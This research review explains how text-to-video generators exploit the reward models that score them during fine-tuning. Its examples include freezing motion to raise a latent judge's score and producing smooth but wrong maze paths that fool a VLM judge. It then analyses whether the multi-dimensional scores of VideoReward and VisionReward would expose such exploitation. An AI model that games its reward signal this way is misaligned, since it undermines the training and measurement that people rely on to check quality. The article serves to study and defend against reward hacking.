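# Multi-Dimensional Video Reward Models as a Guard Against Reward Hacking

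## How a video generator learns to exploit its judge

A video reward model is a neural network that scores generated videos in place of a human rater. Developers use such a model, also called a judge, to fine-tune text-to-video generators. The generator produces videos, the judge scores them, and training makes videos like the high-scoring ones more likely. A generator can raise its score without making better videos, because the score is only an estimate of what people would say. Multi-dimensional reward models, one proposed guard against this, replace the single overall score with separate scores for different aspects (or dimensions) of a video, such as visual quality, motion quality and fidelity to the text prompt. Two prominent examples are VideoReward, from the VideoAlign project, and VisionReward.

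### Generators, judges and fine-tuning

A text-to-video generator turns random noise into a video that fits a written prompt, typically in a few dozen steps. Most current generators work on compressed video. An encoder shrinks each clip into a smaller array of numbers, called its latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. The network between the encoder and decoder is usually a transformer, which language models also use, as Li, Gu and colleagues explain in their survey *Video Generation Models* (2026).

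Many of these generators are flow-based. Training takes the latent x₀ of a real clip and an array of pure noise x₁, and blends them:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The direction from clip to noise is v = x₁ − x₀. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and training minimises the squared error of its prediction of v. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise (t = 1) and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 0. Diffusion generators, the older family, predict the added noise instead.

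All of this training teaches the generator to imitate. The survey notes that a generator trained this way tends to reproduce the average web video, including motion blur and static scenes. Developers fine-tune it to bring the output closer to what people want, so they need a way to measure that.

A judge is trained on comparisons in which annotators watch two videos for the same prompt and pick the better one. The judge, usually built on a vision-language model (VLM, a network that takes images or video together with text), gives each video a score r. The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer video A to video B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and nothing ties it to human opinion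 for videos unlike the ones the annotators saw.

Fine-tuning then maximises a single quantity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced VideoReward, write it as:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_orig)

Here y is the prompt and x a video that the generator makes for it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned generator's distribution of videos lies from the original generator's. This second term is the KL penalty: it charges the generator for moving away from where it started, and β sets the price. The optimum has a simple form:

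p_new(x | y) ∝ p_orig(x | y) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal fine-tuned generator multiplies each video's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If a judge scores motionless videos one point too high, then with a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of a motionless video, relative to an equally good moving one, by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits how far the generator's distribution moves from the original, but it applies equally whether the points are deserved or not.

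Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes this objective using pairs of videos labeled better and worse, without scoring any videos during training. It raises the probability the generator assigns to the better video, relative to the original generator, and lowers it for the worse one. Computing the probability of a finished video is impractical with a flow-based generator, so Flow-DPO uses prediction errors instead. It compares how accurately the new and original networks predict the direction v, and trains the new network to gain accuracy on the better video and lose it on the worse one. The judge can still influence training through the labels. Liu and colleagues had VideoReward relabel their training pairs, so any mistake in its scores about which video is better carries over into the labels.

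Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the generator produce fresh videos throughout training. For each prompt it samples a group of them (eight, in the maze-solving study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Wan-R1*), scores each one and computes its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four videos scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the steps that led to positive advantages more likely and those that led to negative ones less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and usually a KL penalty. Ordinary flow sampling always turns the same starting noise into the same video, so GRPO adds a little new noise along the way to produce variants to compare. Developers use GRPO with learned judges as well as with checks that a program can carry out, so the survey is too narrow in presenting it as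 a replacement for learned judges. Subtracting the group mean cancels any error that a judge makes equally on every video for a prompt, but it doesn't cancel an error that favours some of those videos over others.

### Errors that training can use

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without improving, or while worsening, what the score should measure. An inaccurate judge does not by itself cause it. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) treats noisy annotation and susceptibility to hacking as separate problems. The distinction is useful because random errors push the generator in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel over many prompts, while errors that always point the same way add up.

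A judge with a systematic content preference makes that second kind of error, scoring some type of content higher whether or not its quality is better. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences in five off-the-shelf VLMs. They asked each model about the quality of photographs and compared how strongly it favoured the answer "good" over "poor". Relative to human opinion, all five models gave too much credit for colourfulness and too little for sharpness. On one of the test sets, colourfulness had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.02), while sharpness tracked them better than any other image statistic in the comparison (0.60). The models held better information internally, since a simple linear formula fitted to their last layer agreed with human rankings at 0.84 to 0.91, against 0.54 to 0.80 for the answers they gave. However, the study tested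 only still images and did not train a generator on the scores.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, optimised against a biased judge and traced the bias to people. Their 47 participants ranked the faces they found more attractive as better images, even among real photographs and even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity. For four of the five image judges they tested that were trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated with the score most strongly among 40 facial attributes. The researchers then gave image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and spent 20 steps adjusting the starting noise to raise the score given by one of those judges, HPSv2.1. With the generator PixArt-α, the judge's average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the images moved away from the prompt, with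 attractiveness, as predicted by a separate classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rising from 0.15 to 0.87.

The fifth judge, ImageReward, showed the weakest pull towards attractive faces. Its annotators had rated text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately before giving an overall ranking, and Mannering and colleagues suspect that this procedure helped. This is weak evidence in favour of breaking quality into parts. But the procedure did not remove ImageReward's content preferences in general. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, optimised images of people using prompts that did not mention race. When ImageReward or HPS was the judge, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that had started with Black subjects as showing White subjects after optimisation.

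### Two cases of exploitation

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) followed a video generator checkpoint by checkpoint as it exploited a fixed judge. The generator was Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open model. The judge was a latent reward model rather than a VLM, and it gave partly denoised latents a single score without decoding them into frames. It consisted of a small scoring network on top of features from the generator's own eighth block. Su and colleagues trained the scoring network on preference pairs, froze it, and then sent the gradient of the score back into the generator through the last denoising step, without DPO or GRPO.

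With no restraint, the videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100, while the reward sat near its ceiling. In another run the generator also kept training on its original prediction task with real videos, as an anchor. The decline was slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
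| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns come from VBench, a public benchmark that measures many aspects of generated video separately. Dynamic degree measures movement, here as the percentage of 72 test videos that count as moving. It fell from 68.06 to 27.78, or from 49 moving videos at the start to 20 at the end. Imaging quality, which concerns the technical quality of the frames, fell by less than four points. Subject consistency rose, as one would expect, because an object that stays still looks the same from frame to frame.

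Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator producing, within a few hundred updates, latents unlike anything in the judge's training data, for which the judge's scores no longer tracked quality. Their measurements fit this explanation. By step 1,000 the generated latents had clustered together in the judge's feature space and scored 0.781 on average, against 0.540 for real videos. But training had widened an existing error, since the judge already scored generated latents at 0.666 and real ones at 0.551 at step 0.

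The study's results call for some caution. In a second run with a fixed judge, movement stayed close to its original level but imaging quality dropped to 60.01 by step 500, so the two runs did not degrade in the same way. A separate plot of an anchored run shows no clear upward trend in reward over 2,500 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the steady climb in the table. A judge that passes gradients directly into the generator is also unusually easy to exploit, so collapse should be slower with VLM judges, even if it follows the same pattern.

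Su and colleagues propose a remedy, also called CORE, that refits the scoring network before every generator update, using the generator's latest videos along with good and bad real ones. It trains the generator only to match the score of a real video. With this method, dynamic degree reached 86.72 at step 600, but imaging quality was 64.40, hardly better than at the end of the run in the table.

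The maze study, *Wan-R1*, shows how a VLM judge can fail. The generator receives a picture of a maze and must produce a video of an object travelling along the correct path to the goal. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to fine-tune a generator already trained on demonstrations, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM, judging whether each video solved the maze. The generator learned to show the object moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores, apparently because the movement looked purposeful. It gave one visibly glitchy video a perfect 1.0 and commented that there were "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present".

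After this training, the generator matched the correct path exactly in 11.1% of regular mazes, down from 33.3% before fine-tuning. With a reward that tracked the object and checked its path against the solution, it did so in 61.1%. The judge was an off-the-shelf model working from a prompt, with no training on mazes or video preferences, and a purpose-built one might have taken longer to exploit. Still, because the judge gave a single verdict, the generator could earn credit for following the right path just by making the object move smoothly.

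### The argument for separate scores

In the CORE run, VBench's separate measurements showed the damage, which did not appear in the judge's single score. This suggests having the judge score each quality separately. The argument that this would protect the generator has five premises.

1. One overall score hides which quality the generator sacrificed. A video that gains two points in visual quality and loses one in motion ends up with the same total as a video that gains one point and loses nothing. *Astrolabe* (2026), a method for fine-tuning fast video generators, gives this as its reason for using three rewards: a single number obscures particular qualities and often encourages a generator to exploit one at the expense of the others. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a case in which a lone visual-quality reward pushed a generator towards static video until its developers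 added a motion reward.

2. Separate scores expose the sacrifice. They can do so only if the lost quality has a score of its own. A judge with dimensions for subject consistency and smoothness, but none for the amount of movement, could have recorded the freezing of the CORE videos as progress.

3. The training signal acts on what the scores expose. A developer who reads three scores can see a trade between them, but a training procedure that receives only their sum cannot respond to it. The path-checking reward in the maze study was itself a weighted sum, and one of its terms penalised videos in which the walls of the maze changed. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6% while the measure of an intact maze fell from 94.1 to 73.0. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open, but the drop happened with a score for that very quality in the reward. *Rethinking Reward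 Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) likewise names shortcuts under composite rewards as a recurring failure.

4. Each score measures what its name says. Liu, Liu and colleagues listed "entangled" scores among the faults of the judges that came before VideoReward. *Astrolabe* takes its motion score from VideoReward but feeds it greyscale video, so that colour and texture have less influence on the result. That precaution would be pointless if a motion score responded only to motion.

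5. The scores do not all fail together. *Astrolabe* relies on this when it applies its KL penalty selectively, to videos that one reward ranks far above where the others rank them. Disagreement can serve as an alarm only if the rewards make different mistakes. There is reason to doubt that they always do, given that five VLMs shared a weakness for colourful images and four image judges shared one for attractive faces. The dimensions of a single judge have even more in common, often including the network and the annotators.

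The argument needs all five premises. If the training signal ignores the separate scores, they only help the developer monitor the model. If a score measures something other than what its name suggests, or if all the scores miss the same flaw, they can all rise while the video gets worse. None of the premises is true by definition, and evidence for one lends little support to the others.

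## How VideoReward produces three scores

VideoReward gives each video separate scores for visual quality (VQ), motion quality (MQ) and text alignment (TA). Whether each score measures what it is named for depends on what the annotators judged and how the network turns their judgments into numbers.

### The comparisons

To build VideoReward, Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. They used GPT-4o to expand the prompts and removed those that were repetitive, unsafe or irrelevant to motion. A rewriting step then produced the final 16,000 detailed prompts. Twelve text-to-video generators turned these into 108,000 videos of three to six seconds. The team then formed 182,000 pairs of videos, each pair made by two different generators from the same prompt.

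Six of the generators predate Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024. The other six date from March to September 2024, and their videos fill about 82% of the places in the pairs. VideoReward was therefore trained mainly on the output of 2024 generators, and its scores for videos from newer generators are extrapolations.

For each pair, annotators chose the better video or called a tie, separately on each of the three dimensions. Three people judged each pair independently, and another reviewer settled any disagreement. The annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5 on each dimension, so the team could compare a reward model trained on comparisons with one trained on ratings. The team used another 13,000 pairs, with prompts absent from the training set, for validation.

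When the two videos in a pair come from different generators, the three labels often favour the same video, because a stronger generator tends to produce sharper pictures, smoother movement and a closer match to the prompt. A network can then get many of the labels right in all three dimensions by recognising the look of the stronger generator.

### What the annotators judged

The annotation guidelines define visual quality by the static properties of the picture: whether its content is plausible, how sharp and detailed it is, how attractive it is, and whether it is free of disturbing material. Text alignment covers the match with the prompt's subject, actions, environment, style and camera movement. Motion quality has six criteria:

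- continuity and stability between frames
- movement that obeys physical laws
- movement that looks harmonious and not stiff
- clear edges around things that move
- movement that is easy to identify
- "dynamic degree", which the guidelines explain as clear movement that avoids still scenes

So motion quality includes the amount of motion. The written instructions VideoReward receives with each video also tell it to give a low motion score if the video is mostly static. In principle, a generator that freezes its videos should lose MQ points.

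But the annotators gave one verdict for all six criteria, and stillness helps with some of them. A motionless clip has no flicker and no smeared edges around moving limbs. An annotator who compares a clean, nearly still clip with one that has more movement but a deformed hand has to decide how much the movement makes up for the hand. The published summary of the guidelines sets no weights for this, and the MQ label records only the verdict. The motion score can therefore hide a clip's weakness on one criterion behind its strength on another. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that VideoReward's motion score favoured versions with held frames over the original clips in 89% of cases, which is evidence that the trained model gives stillness too much credit.

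The dimensions also overlap. If a prompt describes a dog jumping but the dog in the video stands still, the video should lose TA points for the missing action and may lose MQ points for the lack of movement. Safety is part of visual quality, and harmful content should get the lowest possible rating under the instructions, so a low VQ score doesn't necessarily mean the picture is poor.

### Learning from ties

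The plain Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so a team using it has to discard tied pairs or count each one as a win for one of the videos. For video, that would waste many labels. Judging from the baseline figures of Liu and colleagues, annotators called a tie in about 59% of the pairs in their test set on motion, 47% on visual quality and 37% on text alignment.

VideoReward uses an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the idea behind it: a person's perception is only so sharp, and someone who perceives a difference smaller than some threshold will declare a tie. A parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold:

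P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B))

P(B preferred) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ · exp(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

When θ = 1, the tie probability is zero and the formula reduces to the plain version. Larger values of θ make ties more likely. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5 after experimenting.

Take two videos with the same motion score. Each is preferred with probability 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6, which leaves 2/3 for a tie. Now let A score two points more than B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, the probability that people prefer A is 7.39/(7.39 + 5), or about 0.60. For B it is 1/(1 + 5 × 7.39), or about 0.03, and a tie has the remaining 0.38 (the figures are rounded). Other gaps work the same way:

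| A's lead in score | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | A preferred, plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

A has to lead by more than ln 5, or about 1.61 points, before a preference for it becomes more likely than not.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' label. For a tied pair, this loss is about 0.41 when the scores are equal and 0.98 when they are two points apart, so training pulls the scores of tied videos together. Discarding ties removes this pull. Liu and colleagues trained both versions and compared the score gaps on the validation pairs. Under the plain formula, many tied pairs had wider gaps than some pairs with a clear winner. The version with ties separated the two kinds of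 pair much better.

The treatment of ties also changes the gaps between scores, which matters because fine-tuning depends on how far apart two videos score as well as on which scores higher. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that when annotators who see no difference have to pick a winner at random, a model trained on their picks with the plain formula learns gaps that are too small. With θ = 5, a true gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.30. If the ties are discarded instead, the same formulas give a gap of about 3.12. In the ideal solution of the fine-tuning objective with β = 1, a gap of 2 favours the better video by a factor of 7.4, and a gap of 3.12 by a factor of about 23. Modelling the ties avoids both distortions, provided that θ fits the annotators.

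A single value of θ probably doesn't fit all three dimensions, because annotators chose ties much more often for motion than for text alignment. With θ fixed, the network can represent frequent ties only by keeping scores close together, which probably narrows the range of MQ scores. Liu and colleagues normalise each dimension's scores on the validation set before averaging them into an overall score. This puts the dimensions on a common scale but also magnifies small differences in any dimension whose raw scores are close together.

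### Keeping the prompt out of two scores

VideoReward builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. The model converts the video frames into a sequence of vectors, adds a vector for each text token (word fragment), and passes the sequence through many layers. At each layer, causal attention lets a position draw on the positions before it but not on those after it.

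VideoReward samples video at two frames per second, so a clip of three to six seconds becomes roughly 6 to 12 still images. Liu and colleagues found that sampling at a constant rate made motion judgments considerably more accurate than sampling a constant number of frames per clip, especially when the training clips differed in length.

Earlier judges with several scores usually took the final layer's vector at the last position and applied a separate set of weights to it for each dimension. By that position the model has processed the prompt as well as the video, so the same video can receive different visual-quality scores under different prompts. This is context leakage, where information about the prompt enters a score that should depend on the video alone. It makes the scores less separate, because a video could score higher on visual quality for matching its prompt, and a developer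 would see one improvement in two scores.

VideoReward's remedy is to read each score at a different position. Liu and colleagues added three special tokens that carry no ordinary meaning and only mark where to read a score. After some general instructions, which follow the video, the input runs in this order:

1. The criteria for visual quality, then the VQ token
2. The criteria for motion quality, then the MQ token
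3. The criteria for text alignment and the prompt, then the TA token

The same linear layer converts the final vector at each of the three tokens into a score. VideoReward's "motion head", as some papers call it, is this layer's output at the MQ token.

The prompt comes after the VQ and MQ tokens in the input, so it cannot affect either score. This holds for every video, including videos unlike anything in the training data, and fine-tuning a generator cannot change it.

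The guarantee covers only one route, however:

| Score | Prompt | Video frames | Other scores' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ | Hidden | Visible | None |
| MQ | Hidden | Visible | VQ |
| TA | Visible | Visible | VQ and MQ |

The VQ token has access to every frame, so the visual score can respond to movement. The MQ token has access to colour and sharpness, and to what the network has already computed at the VQ token. *Astrolabe*'s greyscale input removes the colour, which the token order can't do. The TA token has access to everything. It needs the frames for comparison with the prompt, but this means its score can also reward a beautiful picture.

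The three scores share most of their machinery too. Liu and colleagues trained the whole vision encoder, the part that converts frames into vectors, and adjusted the language layers with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network. All three scores pass through both parts. If the encoder loses a detail, such as a brief deformation of a face, no score can recover it. The shared linear layer computes

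score = w · h + b

where h is the vector at the token and the weights w and b are the same for all three dimensions. In the older design, one vector met three sets of weights. In VideoReward, three vectors meet one set, so the scores can differ only if the layers below have produced different vectors at the three tokens. Training encourages them to do so wherever the labels differ. Where a pair has the same winner in all three dimensions, the network can satisfy the labels with one common impression of quality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that coupling between dimensions may come from correlations in the annotations, and rearranging the tokens does nothing about those.

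Hiding the prompt also has a drawback, because whether a still scene is a fault depends on what the user asked for. For example, the team's test set, *VideoGen-RewardBench*, contains the prompt "Static camera, a metal ball rolls on a smooth tabletop." A video that follows this prompt should contain little movement, but without the prompt, the MQ score cannot distinguish it from a video that the generator failed to animate. The annotators had the prompt when they judged motion, so some of their labels may depend on information that the MQ score lacks.

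Lian and colleagues object more generally to reading scores from a special token. They argue that a single read-out may not capture all the information in a network, because different layers hold different information, from small visual artifacts to the meaning of a scene. In the *Lost in Read-out* study, a linear formula on the last layer, which is close to how VideoReward reads its scores, tracked human rankings well for still images. That is some reassurance, but still images can't contain the brief artifacts that occur in video, so the question remains open for those.

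### How often the scores agree with people

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has 26,500 pairs of videos from 420 prompts and 12 generators. The figures here exclude pairs that annotators rated as ties, so accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs in which the model scored the annotators' preferred video higher. Random guessing would get 50%. VideoReward reached 75.66% for visual quality, 74.70% for motion quality and 72.20% for text alignment. The average of its three normalised scores matched the annotators' separate overall verdict in 73.59% of pairs. VisionReward came second on the overall verdict, with 67.59%.

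VideoReward's lead over other judges should be discounted, because the test favors it. The videos come from a third-party collection, but the VideoReward team gathered the labels itself, following the procedure it had used for its training data. The test therefore measures agreement with the team's own definition of each dimension, which the other judges never learned. VisionReward's single final score was also used for all three dimensions. The training and test sets share at least one video generator, Kling 1.5. On GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark with labels from elsewhere, the lead almost disappears (72.89% against 72.41%). Liu and colleagues used only the TA score there, because the videos differed so much from their training data in picture quality and motion. The result therefore doesn't test VQ or MQ, and leaving them out suggests that the team did not trust them on unfamiliar videos.

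An ablation, in which the team trained versions of the judge with and without particular design choices, shows what each choice contributed. The figures are accuracies without ties, in percent:

| Version | VQ | MQ | TA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1–5 ratings | 73.61 | 65.56 | 70.95 | 70.16 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | 77.10 | 73.50 | 71.62 | 72.58 |
| Comparisons, with ties | 76.31 | 72.40 | 72.12 | 73.39 |
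| Comparisons, with ties and separate tokens | 75.66 | 74.70 | 72.20 | 73.59 |

Learning from comparisons instead of ratings helped motion most, by almost eight points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can often see which of two videos is better even when they would give both the same rating, and that people agree more readily on comparisons than on ratings.

Separate tokens raised MQ by 2.30 points, barely moved TA and slightly lowered VQ. The VQ result fits poorly with the explanation that motivated them, because visual quality was the main example of a score that the prompt could contaminate, yet hiding the prompt didn't improve it. Perhaps the annotators' visual verdicts depended a little on the prompt, so a judge that saw it could predict them better. Some leakage would then raise accuracy while making the score a less pure measure of visual quality. The experiment can't settle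 this, because it measures agreement with labels and not how much a score changes when the prompt does. The gain in motion also combines two effects, since the new design both hides the prompt and gives motion its own position.

Modelling ties improves accuracy when the evaluation includes tied pairs. A prediction counts as a tie if the gap between the two scores falls below a threshold, which the evaluators choose to maximize accuracy. On motion, the version trained with plain Bradley–Terry reached 59.43%, barely above the roughly 59% it could have achieved by always answering "tie". Training with ties raised accuracy to 64.64%, and using separate tokens raised it to 66.03%. The final version therefore beats a constant answer by only about seven points on motion, a smaller advantage than its 74.70% accuracy without tied pairs suggests.

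Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, tested the scores one at a time. They took generated videos and altered one property of each, so that they knew in advance which version was better and why. They then checked whether VideoReward's score for that property was higher for the original:

| Change to the video | Score tested | VideoReward | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | VQ | 78.5% | 84% |
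| One attribute of the prompt changed or removed | TA | 74.1% | 98% |
| New motion generated between original frames | MQ | 84.7% | 100% |
| Frames held to create a stutter | MQ | 71.6% | 93% |
| Six segments of the clip in shuffled order | MQ | 60.8% | 100% |

VideoReward had the best average of the nine reward models in the study. The results support the claim that each score responds to the property in its name, but the response to the order of events is weak. With more frames than its default, VideoReward reached 66.1% on the shuffled clips, so coarse sampling explains only part of the weakness. The test checks that the intended score falls but not that the other two stay the same, so a model that copied one general impression of quality into all three scores could do well on it.

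Li and colleagues also found that the labels in existing benchmarks for video reward models depend mainly on which generators made the videos. A predictor given only the identities of the two generators outperforms most of the reward models. In GRPO, all the videos in a group come from a single generator, so recognising the better generator doesn't help to rank them. Accuracy on pairs from different generators may therefore overstate how well VideoReward ranks the videos it scores during fine-tuning.

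A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a poor guide to how its scores behave once a generator is trained to raise them. A model that makes scattered mistakes can get the same benchmark result as one that always favours the stiller video. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when one variant of Flow-DPO achieved high win rates on VQ and MQ through what they describe as significant reward hacking.

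## How VisionReward builds scores from yes-or-no questions

VisionReward, a judge from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, has a VLM answer 64 yes-or-no questions about a video, and each yes earns a fixed number of points. The *VisionReward* paper (Xu, Huang and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and published at AAAI in March 2026) lists the points for every question, so anyone can calculate what each dimension's score responds to. VideoReward's scores come directly out of a neural network, so developers have to run experiments to find out what changes them.

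### From grades to questions

The team collected 33,000 videos. The generators CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora produced 10,000 each, and the other 3,000 were real clips. Annotators graded every video on 20 narrow aspects, or sub-dimensions, which belong to nine dimensions such as text alignment, stability and "Dynamic" (the amount of motion). For each sub-dimension, they picked an option from a short scale. The scale for sharpness has five options, from "very clear" to "completely blurry". The team turned this scale into four yes-or-no questions: is the video very clear, is it at least clear, does it avoid blur, and does it at least avoid total blur? A video graded "clear" gets one no and three yeses. Yes is the good answer to every question, so a better grade always brings more yeses. Annotators agreed with one another on 89.33% of the resulting answers.

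The grades gave about two million answers, but for many questions one answer was much more common than the other. A VLM trained on all of them could do well by always giving the more common answer. The team therefore discarded surplus answers until each question had about as many yeses as noes, which left 89,473 answers about 28,605 videos. They then fine-tuned CogVLM2-Video, a general-purpose VLM, on these answers for roughly one pass. The released model, *VisionReward-Video*, has 13 billion parameters, compared with VideoReward's two billion.

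The VLM answers some questions much better than others. On 1,000 videos outside the training set, it matched the annotators 93.5% of the time when asked whether an object's shape avoids becoming chaotic, but only 36.6% of the time, worse than chance, when asked whether a video fully complies with the laws of physics. The balanced training data may partly explain the low score, because it trained the VLM to treat yes and no as about equally likely even where the true answer is nearly always no.

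### Learning the weights

Let xᵢ be 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. The total score is a weighted count of the yeses:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Xu and colleagues learned the weights from 1,795 pairs of videos for which annotators had stated an overall preference. They used logistic regression, which here amounts to applying the plain Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two totals. Only questions with different answers for the two videos affect the predicted probability, because the others cancel. The regression starts from provisional weights, predicts a probability p for each pair and corrects every weight:

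change in wᵢ = α · (y − p) · (xᵢ for A − xᵢ for B)

Here y is 1 if people preferred A and 0 if they preferred B, and α is a small step size. Suppose only A gets a yes for completely realistic movement, only B gets a yes for very stable image quality, and the current weights give A a 54% chance. If people preferred A, the realism weight rises by 0.46α and the stability weight falls by 0.46α. The other 62 weights don't change.

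Without correction, this procedure gives some questions negative weights, even though the team worded every question so that a yes indicates an improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute this to correlations among the answers. A sharp video usually has refined details too, so the regression can give refined details too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on sharpness. The predictions stay almost as accurate, but a generator could then raise its score by blurring its videos. To prevent this, the algorithm repeatedly sets negative weights to zero and continues training until the weights settle. The team reports that this masking keeps accuracy high.

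A dimension's score uses the same weights but includes only that dimension's questions:

R(dimension) = sum of wᵢxᵢ over the questions i in that dimension

In VisionReward, the weight of a question about motion depends on how well the answer helps predict which video people preferred overall. Unlike VideoReward, VisionReward doesn't use annotators' judgments of individual dimensions to set the weights.

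### How well the total predicts preferences

On their own benchmark, *MonetBench*, Xu and colleagues report that VisionReward picked the preferred video in 72.1% of pairs, excluding ties. VideoScore, an earlier video judge, scored 54.9%, and the best of the other judges, an image model applied to video, scored 62.5%. On GenAI-Bench, VisionReward reached 74.4%, slightly behind a different image model at 75.4%. The team attributes the difference between the benchmarks to clip length, since a judge that follows movement has more to work with in MonetBench's clips, which last about six seconds, than in GenAI-Bench's, which last about two. Familiarity could also explain the difference, because the MonetBench videos came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training videos.

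VisionReward does less well on other teams' data. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a competing judge, tested VisionReward's overall verdict on VideoGen-RewardBench and got almost the same result as Liu and colleagues. VisionReward scored 67.58%, slightly behind the 68.58% of DOVER, a video-quality model with a single overall score. On 1,822 pairs from another collection, where ties counted, VisionReward was right 37.64% of the time, behind two image judges. *RewardVerse* (2026), which compares the score distributions of six reward models, found that many of VisionReward's scores are near the top of its range, where a checklist has little room left to separate good videos.

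All these results are for VisionReward's total score. Liu and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, used this total as its score for every dimension, so neither comparison tested whether the nine separate scores measure what their names suggest. The published weights allow a partial check of this.

### What the Dynamic score measures

The figures below are calculated from the weights that Xu and colleagues published. The maximum score for a dimension is the sum of its weights, which a video receives if every answer is yes.

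| Dimension | What its questions cover | Questions | Weights above zero | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Match with the prompt | 4 | 3 | 2.348 |
| Fidelity | Fine detail, realistic movement, lettering | 9 | 6 | 1.207 |
| Preservation | Whether objects have and keep the right shape | 7 | 5 | 0.864 |
| Quality | Colour, lighting, sharpness | 14 | 7 | 0.819 |
| Stability | Smooth movement, steady picture, camera work, focus | 12 | 3 | 0.421 |
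| Physics | Physical laws | 4 | 1 | 0.394 |
| Dynamic | Amount of object and camera motion | 8 | 2 | 0.164 |
| Composition | Arrangement of the picture | 2 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Safety | Harmful content | 4 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Total | | 64 | 29 | 6.277 |

More than half of the questions have no effect on any score. Alignment accounts for 37% of the available points and Dynamic for less than 3%. If one video earns every Alignment point and another earns none, but their answers are otherwise identical, the formula gives the first a 91% chance of being preferred. The same difference in Dynamic points gives it a 54% chance.

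The small maximum is a lesser problem than what the Dynamic score is made of. Four of its eight questions ask about the motion of objects: whether it is highly dynamic, dynamic, more than minimal, and not static. All four have a weight of 0.000. The two questions that count ask whether the camera motion is highly dynamic (0.112) and whether it is more than minimal (0.052). For a prompt about a running dog, correct answers would therefore give these scores:

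| Video | Object-motion answers | Camera-motion answers | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog runs fast, camera still | 4 yes | 4 no | 0.000 |
| Dog frozen, camera still | 4 no | 4 no | 0.000 |
| Dog frozen, camera sweeps fast | 4 no | 4 yes | 0.164 |

Freezing the dog doesn't change the Dynamic score, and a frozen dog filmed with a sweeping camera scores higher than a running dog filmed with a fixed one. A developer could not tell from this score during fine-tuning that objects had stopped moving. A rule that forbids the score from falling, such as the one Xu and colleagues use to select training pairs, would not catch this either.

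The total score can still fall when the dog freezes, but only if the prompt names an action, because then the video no longer matches the prompt and may lose alignment points. An object that doesn't move is also more likely to earn points for keeping its shape perfectly (0.184), not becoming chaotic (0.264) and appearing in a very stable picture (0.269). Together these are worth 0.717 points, more than four times the maximum for Dynamic.

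Other scores also have misleading names. The Physics score depends entirely on whether the content is "part of the physical world" (0.394), and the three questions about obeying physical laws have no effect on it. The Safety score is always zero, so harmful content doesn't lower it. Any letters in a video add 0.145 points to Fidelity, nearly as much as the most energetic camera motion adds to Dynamic. On the annotation scale, "no letter" ranks below "bad", so a video with garbled writing scores higher than the same video with no writing.

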